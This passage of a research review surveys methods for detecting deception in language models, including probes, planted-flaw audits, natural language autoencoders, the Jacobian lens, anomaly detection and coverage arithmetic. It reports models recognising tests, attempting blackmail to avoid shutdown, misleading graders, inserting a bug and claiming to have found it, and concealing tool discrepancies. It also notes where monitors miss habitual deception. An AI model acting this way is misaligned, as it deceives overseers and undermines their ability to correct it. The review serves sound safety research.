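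Smith, Chughtai and Nanda examined how Gemma 3 27B responded to an earlier version of that test. The prompt told the model that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and instructed it to reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. It was probably trying to refuse while following the single-letter instruction, since someone who wants to deceive doesn't normally announce it.

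Researchers can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then work out what it believes from what it does. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in a conversation all it does is produce text.

Even perfect labels would not guarantee a general detector, because different deceptions may have nothing in common inside the model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare this to a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens another's line of attack. The program needs no component for discovered attacks, since its ordinary search for good moves can produce them. If deception arises similarly, there may be no deception feature for an SAE to find, however small its error.

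### How far the remedies go

One remedy is to detect statements a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that many probes presented as deception detectors are, in effect, already trained to do this. Hollinsworth and colleagues made the labels more reliable by training mostly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so they didn't have to determine the model's beliefs separately. This works well for an agent that misreports its own actions. But it misses deception that relies on true but misleading statements, and researchers still have to establish what the model believes before they can test whether the detector finds a hidden goal.

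Labels based on a model's written reasoning are usually clear when that reasoning includes an explicit intention to deceive. But if researchers label deceptive responses without such a statement as honest, they can't tell whether a probe detects deception or only the written statement of it.

Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train it to lie about that belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda were initially optimistic about this, but the training sometimes fails to produce the belief, so researchers still have to check that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues' translation test is a good check because it tests for consequences of the belief beyond the lie itself. They surveyed seven earlier families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed what their makers intended. Some earlier lie detectors that seemed to fail may therefore have been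 correct, because the models weren't lying.

Studying deception where it arises naturally avoids some of this artificiality. Agents that use tools are especially promising subjects because their actions can contradict their statements. But such behaviour usually has several possible explanations, as Google DeepMind's study of shutdown showed, and today's models may not yet deceive strategically outside constructed tests.

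Finally, detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results make this more plausible than it looked in 2025, since their probes learned mostly from simple contradictions and still detected many hidden goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda don't rule it out, but they object that nobody can test it without confirmed examples of strategic deception, and that developers would want such evidence before delaying a model because of a probe.

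Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that affects all the remedies. To show that a model is lying, researchers need a way to find out what it believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can expose in some setting, and a detector's score on those lies may be a poor indicator of how well it catches others.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

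Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a flaw that develops over all of training might be more spread out. Shone and Dunlap took advantage of this by comparing neurons before and after training.

The way researchers plant a flaw also strongly affects how often audits succeed. Averaged over all the tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 flaws. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in clinical models with planted biases, where black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily stated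 their bias (a correlation of 0.79). Internal tools helped to uncover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Nobody knows which type of planted flaw, if any, is most like the flaws of a future model.

Some planted flaws barely exist. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed. An auditor who finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may be largely right, yet the benchmark would record a failure. (The larger Llama models, which produced AuditBench's main results, all showed their flaws more strongly than the original Llama did.)

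Chinese language models offer a partial alternative, because some of them make false statements about politically sensitive subjects even though no researcher planted the behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposed using them to test detection methods, and Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their probes on 90 of its questions. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. They excluded answers that were neither clearly true nor clearly false, and the judge that labelled the rest assessed whether each answer was false, not what the model believed. Still, this is some of the best evidence that probes can detect falsehoods nobody planted. Auditors of a newly released model usually don't know in advance which subjects it is likely to lie about, as these researchers did.

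## Reading frontier models during safety audits

The developers of a new commercial model don't know its motives, so nobody can check an audit's findings against known answers. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In tests that tempt a model to misbehave, its measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers suppressed an internal representation of being tested.

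### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic examined how the model's activations had changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger, and that these features responded to emails designed to trick the model into blackmail. Over that time, Claude apparently improved at both recognising and passing the tests.

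Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the model's safety report, gives two examples of suppression's effects. In one test, Claude was under pressure to train the best content filter and had access to real user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while admitting that this broke the rules. In another test, Claude managed mines that were poisoning the water of nearby villages. It normally pointed out that this looked like a test and refused to take part, but with the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production.

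The experiments show that recognising tests was one cause of Claude's good results, but not that Claude was hiding bad intentions. Anthropic notes that awareness of a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Even with the representations suppressed, Claude usually behaved better than two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and otherwise about as well, so test awareness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

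Suppressing a feature is also an imprecise way to find out what it does, because a model that can't represent anything as fake or suspicious may become careless for reasons unrelated to tests. Anthropic therefore also looked at how the features varied naturally across 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, ten for each of 100 tempting prompts. Among the responses that didn't mention being tested, the strength of the test-related features only weakly predicted whether Claude misbehaved, and most of the variation in misbehavior had other causes.

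Outsiders disagreed about how much this mattered. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that test awareness was partly responsible for the low rates of deception, according to Fortune (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that this was not the main explanation, because Claude had also improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use, where it had no way of knowing that it was being tested. Both arguments concern Claude's behaviour, and an outsider would need access to the model's internals to check the claim about its features.

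### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in prose (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of feature strengths.

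An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation *x* in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces a reconstruction *x̂*. As with an SAE, training reduces the average squared distance between *x* and *x̂*.

The two models train at the same time. The reconstructor learns by regression to bring *x̂* closer to *x*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward when the reconstructor makes a smaller error from the verbalizer's text. Neither training objective rewards a description for being true or even readable.

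To get readable text, the team first trains both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of it. After this training, an NLA explains roughly 30–40% of the variance. Joint training raises that to 60–80%, leaving 20–40% unexplained.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better explanations. In some early runs without the summaries, reconstruction improved while the text turned to gibberish. In the later runs, the explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved, though some of the gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. The quality of the writing declined over the same training.

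The two models could also pass information through a code hidden in ordinary-looking text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French and shuffling their points. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the plain meaning of the words.

A more serious problem is that NLAs produce false claims about the passage. The team found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. In one example, an NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The team therefore reads the explanations for recurring themes.

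These checks cover only claims about the passage, which a researcher can compare with the text. Claims that the model is planning something can't be checked this way, and nobody knows how often they are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not count even an implausible explanation as false. If an NLA's explanation mentions dogs while the model reads a recipe, the model is probably not thinking about dogs, but nobody can rule it out. This caution is fair to the method but makes its errors hard to prove.

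The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it may add inferences that the model under study never made. For example, if an activation contains only a hint of a dramatic email about an affair, the verbalizer might infer that the email belongs to a safety test. A linear probe has much less capacity to add something of its own.

Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design, which gives the method some support. Anthropic also released code and trained NLAs for open models so that others can test them. Neither confirms what Anthropic found in Claude, whose weights are not public.

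### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The most convincing result concerns early versions of the model, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian well before Claude switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Claude seemed fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

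The faulty examples are strong confirmation because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. The audit's findings about motives are harder to confirm. In one test, Claude had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported part of this account, indicating that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied more on its own result than on the tool's. The graph is good evidence of where the number came from, but not of Claude's intentions.

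A later audit, of Claude Mythos Preview, found a more worrying case. During training, the model had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA described this as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such explanations reflect a real cause, using a simpler case in Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect.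 This suggests that the explanation captured something Claude was using. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the experiment.

### Measuring unspoken test awareness

The audit's most widely applicable result is that Claude recognised some tests without saying so. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the NLA produced the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

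The team looked for similar signs in 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. For each transcript, they picked 50 tokens at random from Claude's responses and had a language model grade the NLA's explanations. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned being tested.

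The 5% threshold is close to the method's noise level. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Small errors also add up because the method flags a transcript if any one of 50 explanations mentions a test. If one explanation in a thousand did so wrongly, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake.

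Better evidence comes from changing how much a situation looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry exam question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. The measured test awareness was the same or lower in all 11 cases, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness also moved the measurement in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. The team concludes that the measure is useful for comparing evaluations but can't be used to determine how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

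The measure can also miss test awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, it found less than Claude expressed openly, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. The researchers also looked at tokens right next to Claude's remarks about being tested, which gave them a rare chance to check an NLA against something the model had said about its own situation. The NLA's explanations at those tokens still didn't mention a test.

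### The Jacobian lens

NLAs are also slow, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. In July 2026, Anthropic described the Jacobian lens, a tool that needs much less compute and lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) mostly uses it to study Claude Sonnet 4.5.

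If a researcher slightly changes an activation *x* in a middle layer, the activations *y* in the last layer change too, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of these effects is called a Jacobian, and mathematicians write it as ∂*y*/∂*x*. The effects differ from one text to another, so the team averages them over 1,000 texts:

*J* = E[∂*y*/∂*x*]

Multiplying *x* by *J* gives an estimate of what *x* would contribute to the last layer in a typical text. The model's final step then converts that estimate into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a concept can score highly if the model would be ready to mention it in many situations, even if it isn't about to do so in this one.

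For example, the team told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in what Claude wrote.

The lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the patterns that a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, can form. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but Claude seems to depend on it for reporting and reasoning about a concept. The team split the representations of various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and tried to change its choice before it answered. Changing the part inside the J-space put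 the new choice among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the part outside.

When the researchers removed the strongest J-space directions, Claude could still write fluently, classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. But in the strongest version of the experiment, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required it to work out an unstated intermediate step.

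An SAE could therefore in principle reconstruct 90% of the variance and miss the part that Claude uses for much of its silent reasoning.

### What lies outside the J-space

Much of the remaining activity seems to be routine processing, such as tracking grammar. But the model can also use fairly specific information without putting it into the J-space. When Claude writes text with lines of a fixed width, it counts the characters it has written and starts a new line at the right point, but the count doesn't show up in the lens unless someone asks for it.

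Deception could work in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might carry out well-practised misbehaviour automatically, without involving the J-space. A monitor based on the lens would be most likely to catch a model working out how to deceive someone for the first time, and might miss one that does it by habit.

The lens also leaves out concepts that have no single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the words relate, so a reader who sees "leverage" and "threat" in a list can't tell who is threatening whom. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, perhaps because nothing there belongs in the J-space or because the lens can't read what is there. For these reasons, the team says it isn't comfortable claiming that monitoring the J-space would be enough.

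### What the lens added to Anthropic's audits

Gurnee and colleagues re-examined whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. They used a blackmail scenario in which an executive who is having an affair plans to shut Claude down. As Claude read the emails, the lens listed "leverage", "blackmail" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

The team then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this second kind, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". The share of responses in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 responses to 13 in 180, or 7%.

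These figures resemble the original ones even though the team used a different tool, so the first result is less likely to have been an accident of how Anthropic chose its features. But Anthropic was still testing its own model, and the 180 responses came from only six prompts. Removing "fake" and "sham" may also have made Claude less suspicious in general. In most of the remaining responses, Claude refused because blackmail is wrong, so test awareness was not its only reason for behaving well.

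The lens also found suspicious words in material from the Opus 4.6 audit. In an internal coding session, Claude failed to find a security flaw, inserted one itself and presented it as a discovery. The lens listed "panic" as Claude changed course and "fake" as it began to add the flaw, before it had written anything that suggested deception. The behaviour was already visible in the transcript, so the lens is mainly useful for judging whether Claude knew what it was doing, and "fake" is fairly good evidence that it did.

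When Claude silently replaced a tool's wrong answer with the right one, as in the example with 491 and 492, the lens listed "hiding" before the tool had returned the wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues think the word reflects the system prompt, which had told Claude that the user couldn't see the tool's results. Out of context, the word could easily be mistaken for evidence of a plan to deceive.

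Anthropic invited two outside neuroscientists, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, to comment on this work. They helped develop the theory that inspired it, in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic was still revising its paper while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. The commentary is therefore a form of expert review, but not a replication.

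Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. *JLence*, an informal project, rebuilt the method from the published description and used a single laptop to run its experiments on small Qwen and Gemma models. These projects can show that the lens works outside Anthropic, but they can't show what Claude was thinking when it considered blackmail.

Anthropic has also used the J-space to change a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues took tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed, added a request to reflect on its principles, and trained the model to write a thoughtful answer. They then tested it without that request. On a test in which an AI agent has invented a software bug and has to report on its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the J-space, and removing the directions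 for such words raised the score back to 0.22.

This is good evidence that the words had a causal effect. It also shows that training on text can change the lens's readings, even if developers never train on those readings. Developers may therefore find it hard to keep internal evidence separate from training, as Amodei hopes they can, because teaching a model to talk about honesty may also fill its J-space with reassuring words.

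### Newer models and real incidents

Models still recognise when they are being tested. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier ones, and that its internal representations largely seem to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour, but wants to keep watching the trend. The modest effects fit the evidence from Sonnet 4.5, where the test-related features explained only a little of the variation.

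The J-space experiments suggest that researchers may still be able to read some of the reasoning that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, no longer need to write down. Removing J-space directions damaged Claude's answers to maths problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. A model that stops writing out its steps may therefore have to keep more of them in the J-space, where researchers can look for them. This is a hopeful inference from Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may store their intermediate steps in a form the lens can't read.

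People who investigate real incidents, such as the cyberattacks by Claude models that Lindsey's team has studied, have one advantage over auditors. They can see in the logs what the model did, and usually need to work out why. But agents can produce very long transcripts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators therefore have to choose which parts to read, and may miss the moment when the model decided to act. The Jacobian lens needs little enough compute to run on the whole transcript, so they could use it to choose passages for the NLA. However, the two methods may miss some of the same things, since both depend on what a model can put into words.

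### Goodfire's assessment at OpenAI

Almost all of the evidence above comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its models from within the company. One of them is Goodfire, where Cammarata works. It will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor training runs, find out what goes wrong in them and improve alignment.

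Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz welcomes the extra help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

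Apollo, which is also taking part, has negotiated terms better suited to an independent check. It will publish two reports, which will identify any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo will also examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning of a model that tried to undermine its developers. This is close to a question about coverage, though Apollo's task is not limited to interpretability.

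Mowshowitz's main complaint is that OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators fall well short of what it promised. In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them the same access as employees. The November agreements are for short pilots, give the evaluators no access to the company's internal chat and limit which employees they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say this makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants, though they may hold a grudge.

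Goodfire could still learn a lot from this access, since outsiders normally can't examine these models' internals. But if OpenAI uses Goodfire's readings to adjust a training run, it will need other evidence that the adjustment worked.

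## What a clean interpretability result can establish

If an auditor with Goodfire's kind of access examined a new model's internals and found no sign of deception, the developer would have to decide how much more confident to be that the model is safe. That depends largely on the coverage of the auditor's tools, which nobody has measured.

### Finding deception and proving there is none

One good example is enough to show that a model deceives people. When an NLA described the variable "No_macro_used" as a trick, researchers could look at the code and see that the variable was false. They didn't have to understand the rest of the model, and the example would have been enough even if the NLA had missed many other cases.

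To show that a model does not deceive anyone, researchers must make a claim about every part of it and every situation it may encounter. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda asks how they would know they hadn't missed the relevant circuit, and whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. He is more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but thinks developers learn little from failing to find any.

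A suspicious result gives researchers something to investigate. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people won't take strong action because of a decoded thought or a probe, even a probe that fires more when the model gets a fake opportunity to escape. It argues that researchers have to show behaviour that many people can understand. Redwood still thinks that tools for reading internals could be quite useful, because they may lead researchers to behaviour that would otherwise be hard to find. A clean result gives them no such lead, so the developer has to rely on the method itself.

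The result also applies only to what the auditor looked for. One reader of Nanda's essay imagined an AI that takes away people's freedom for their own good. This AI would have no hostile thoughts, so a search for them would find nothing.

### How far a clean result should reassure

Made-up numbers can show the effect of coverage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding some kind of deception. The method catches 90% of the deception it covers. It also raises an alarm by accident on 5% of honest models and 5% of models whose deception it doesn't cover. Let *c* be the coverage, meaning the chance that a deceptive model's deception is of a kind the method covers.

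An honest model gets a clean result with probability 0.95. A deceptive one gets a clean result with probability

*q* = 0.10*c* + 0.95(1 − *c*)

By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with a clean result is deceptive is

0.10*q* / (0.10*q* + 0.90 × 0.95)

| Coverage | Chance that a deceptive model gets a clean result | Chance of deception after a clean result | Chance of deception after an alarm |
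|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| Half | 52.5% | 5.8% | 51% |
| A tenth | 86.5% | 9.2% | 23% |

A clean result is very informative at full coverage, but at one-tenth coverage the developer learns almost nothing from it, even though the method works just as well on the kinds of deception it covers. An alarm loses less of its value as coverage falls. At half coverage, it still raises the chance of deception from 10% to about 51%, which is ample reason to investigate.

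Better detection of the covered kinds of deception helps only a little. If the method with half coverage never missed a covered deception, the chance of deception after a clean result would fall only from 5.8% to 5.3%. Extending coverage from 50% to 60% would lower it further, to 4.9%. Repeating the scan at half coverage can't bring the chance below 5.3% either, because every scan will miss the kinds of deception the method doesn't cover. To reduce the chance to one in a thousand, a developer would need coverage of about 99.1%, even with perfect detection.

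It can therefore be worth accepting more false alarms in return for broader coverage. A method with full coverage that raised false alarms on 30% of honest models would leave a 1.6% chance of deception after a clean result, compared with 5.8% for the more precise method with half coverage. However, the developer would spend a lot of time investigating honest models.

Experiments measure how well probes detect lies that researchers could plant or label, not how much of a model's deception they would catch. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* considers probes valuable for tasks where people can judge the result from the text, such as spotting attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It argues that researchers will need better mechanistic interpretability or better behavioural tests to evaluate probes for internal deception. When asked whether recent probes had changed his view,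 Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, but he thought they might in a well-studied domain, on a well-studied model.

A developer who doesn't know the coverage can still use the formula by plugging in the average of the plausible values. If full, half and one-tenth coverage seem equally likely, that average is 53%, which leaves a 5.5% chance of deception after a clean result. It would be wrong to quote 1.2% just because the method did well in testing. A model under enough pressure might also start making its internals misleading, which would reduce the coverage without anyone noticing.

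### Running only the part that researchers understand

A reader commenting under Nanda's essay proposed running only the 99.9% of a model that researchers understood, which would avoid having to prove a negative. The reader hoped this reduced model would be capable enough to automate research, or could act as a trusted overseer while researchers worked on the remainder. Another reader suggested building a new model from the understood parts, though not any time soon.

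This plan is attractive because nobody has to know what the discarded part does. An SAE's reconstruction can omit a rare direction that makes a model sabotage code, with little effect on the average error. This is normally a weakness, but it becomes a modest advantage if developers run only the reconstruction, because the sabotage disappears too. However, the reconstruction also loses a lot of rare knowledge that the model needs to be useful.

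One reply estimated that existing explanations account for at most 20–50% of the small parts they describe. If that is right, a model reduced to the parts we understand would be badly damaged. A model can also be badly damaged when its score seems close to 99.9%, as GPT-4 was when it scored 98.2% with an SAE inserted.

In another reply, a commenter questioned whether researchers understand the part they would keep. An SAE's reconstruction preserves the exact strength of each active feature, while the label describes only the concept. If the California feature has a strength of 3.72 in one text and 3.78 in another, the label "California" fits both equally well, but later layers receive the exact numbers and may respond to the difference. The commenter worried that reconstructions could "smuggle in lots of things" this way.

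Feature strengths could carry a lot of information that the labels leave out. If 100 features are active on a token, and later layers can distinguish eight levels of strength that the label treats as the same, the strengths could carry 100 × log₂8 = 300 bits of unexplained information. By comparison, choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only about 17 bits. This calculation doesn't show that models use that capacity, but any information they do store there would still be present when a developer runs the reconstruction.

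The obvious remedy is to discard the measured strengths and use only those that a written explanation predicts, as in Gao's substitution test. The writer who raised the problem would still worry about what could emerge from a long tail of special-case rules that each make sense separately. The same writer put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a system people thought they understood at probably more than 0.1%. That risk is not negligible next to the 0.1% of the model left out.

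The proposal to build a replacement for the model is sound in principle, and it is one of the few that would make it harmless not to understand everything in the original. But it requires far more understanding than anyone has achieved. Explaining half of a small circuit can be enough to detect that a model is lying, but not to build a replacement.

### Proving a bound on what is left

Instead of discarding the unexplained part, researchers can try to prove a limit on how much harm it does. The best-developed attempt is the compact proofs method, which turns an explanation of a model into a guarantee about its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how it works. Researchers write a verifier, a program *V* that takes the model's weights *θ* and an explanation *E*, and returns a number that the model's accuracy can't fall below:

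*V*(*θ*, *E*) ≤ accuracy of the model on a chosen distribution of inputs

They want this number to be as close as possible to the true accuracy, and the proof to take as little computation as possible.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on models that pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, a researcher could run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, nearly 17 million, without understanding how it works. If the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, there is a shorter way. In a simplified version of the proof, the verifier could check which number gets more attention in each of the 64² = 4,096 possible pairs, check that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly, and combine the results. This takes far less work, but it is possible only because the researcher understands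 how the model works.

A wrong explanation here can produce a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the verifier has to allow for everything the explanation fails to account for. This protection is rare in interpretability, where wrong but plausible explanations often go unnoticed. The 2024 work also found that researchers could use the tightness of the bound to grade how faithful an explanation was.

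The same strictness makes the method hard to extend. Small leftover effects always remain, such as the bit of attention that goes to the smaller numbers. If the explanation doesn't include which way they push the answer, the proof has to cover the case where they all push it the wrong way. With 10,000 effects of size 0.001, that worst case totals 10. If their directions were random, the total would typically be about √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* calls this "compounding structureless errors" and identifies it as a key obstacle.

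The models in that work had a single layer, with attention as its only processing block. Even a proof for a large model would have limited value against deception, because honesty, unlike accuracy on a sum or a list, has no exact definition. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy over a million inputs would also permit a thousand failures without identifying them.

### Heuristic explanations

Researchers could relax the worst-case assumption. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies estimators that weigh arguments about a quantity without requiring a proof. It contrasts them with formal verification, citing robustness guarantees that researchers proved in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Like formal verification, heuristic arguments wouldn't depend on human understanding, so they might work for networks that have no explanation short enough for a person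 to follow.

In the example above, a heuristic estimator could put the total effect of the leftovers at about 0.1 until someone supplied an argument that they were related. That estimate is sensible for ordinary inputs but dangerous to rely on for safety. If training had arranged the leftovers to all line up when a particular trigger appears, the total on that input would be 10, and the estimator would have no basis for predicting it.

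*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests learning the explanation by gradient descent while the network itself is being trained the same way. The explanation would consist of features that let an estimator correctly predict that the network earns a high average reward, and nobody would need to read those features. Both works describe this as a hope, and neither demonstrates it on a language model.

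### Looking for unusual reasons

The main proposed use for such explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which tries to flag cases where a model does well for an unusual reason. For example, a coding model normally passes tests because its code works, but it could get the same score by altering the tests. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* defines an anomaly as an input on which the model has a low loss for a different reason than the one behind its low average loss. To find one, researchers would check whether the explanation of the low average loss also predicts success on the new input. If it doesn't, and the model succeeds anyway, they would flag the input.

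This approach is attractive because nobody has to list the kinds of deception in advance. A reader of Nanda's essay gave the example of a model that is writing a cake recipe while its activations represent complex bioengineering. An auditor could tell that something was odd without a theory of what the model was doing. Sharkey and colleagues agree that researchers may not need detailed descriptions of a model's mechanisms for this. Researchers do need to know where one mechanism ends and another begins, but current SAEs show which features are active, not which mechanisms in the weights are operating.

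*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) therefore compares inputs through the weights. The defender has a trained model, knows nothing about how it was trained, and has a trusted set of examples on which it behaves normally. The method uses influence functions, which estimate how much the model's result on one example would change if another example had counted slightly more in training. In their standard form, the influence of a trusted example *i* on a new input *t* is proportional to

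*g*ₜᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ

where each *g* lists how the loss on that example changes with each weight, and *H* describes how the training loss curves. If two examples depend on the same weights in similar ways, the influence is large. An input that no trusted example influences probably relies on some other mechanism.

Anomaly detectors have been tested on much larger models than compact proofs have, but with mixed results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested several detectors on a Mistral model and a Meta model with at least 31 layers. Quirky models are trained to answer differently when a certain cue appears, and the detector has to notice when they do. On SciQ, a set of science questions, one detector had an AUROC of 0.637 on the Mistral model and 0.386 on the Meta model. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate abnormal cases as more normal than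 ordinary ones. Several other detectors also scored below 0.5 on the Meta model. SciQ is only one dataset, but on questions like these, a clean result from these detectors would be very weak evidence that a model was behaving normally.

A better detector would still depend on its trusted set. Suppose a model behaves well on the trusted examples because it expects someone to check its work. The detector would learn to treat the model's calculation about being checked as normal, and could then fail to flag the same calculation when it leads the model to misbehave unobserved.

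### How behavioural testing compares

Behavioural tests can't prove that a problem is absent either. In a post about how it measures alignment, OpenAI says that nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies. It uses fixed tests for known problems, observes models at work, and has AI agents search for new failures.

One clear advantage of observing a model's behavior is that developers can put a statistical limit on its failure rate. If a developer draws *n* conversations at random from real use and finds no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so three thousand clean conversations would put it below about 0.1%. Interpretability has no equivalent calculation, because nobody can draw a random sample from all the ways a model might deceive someone.

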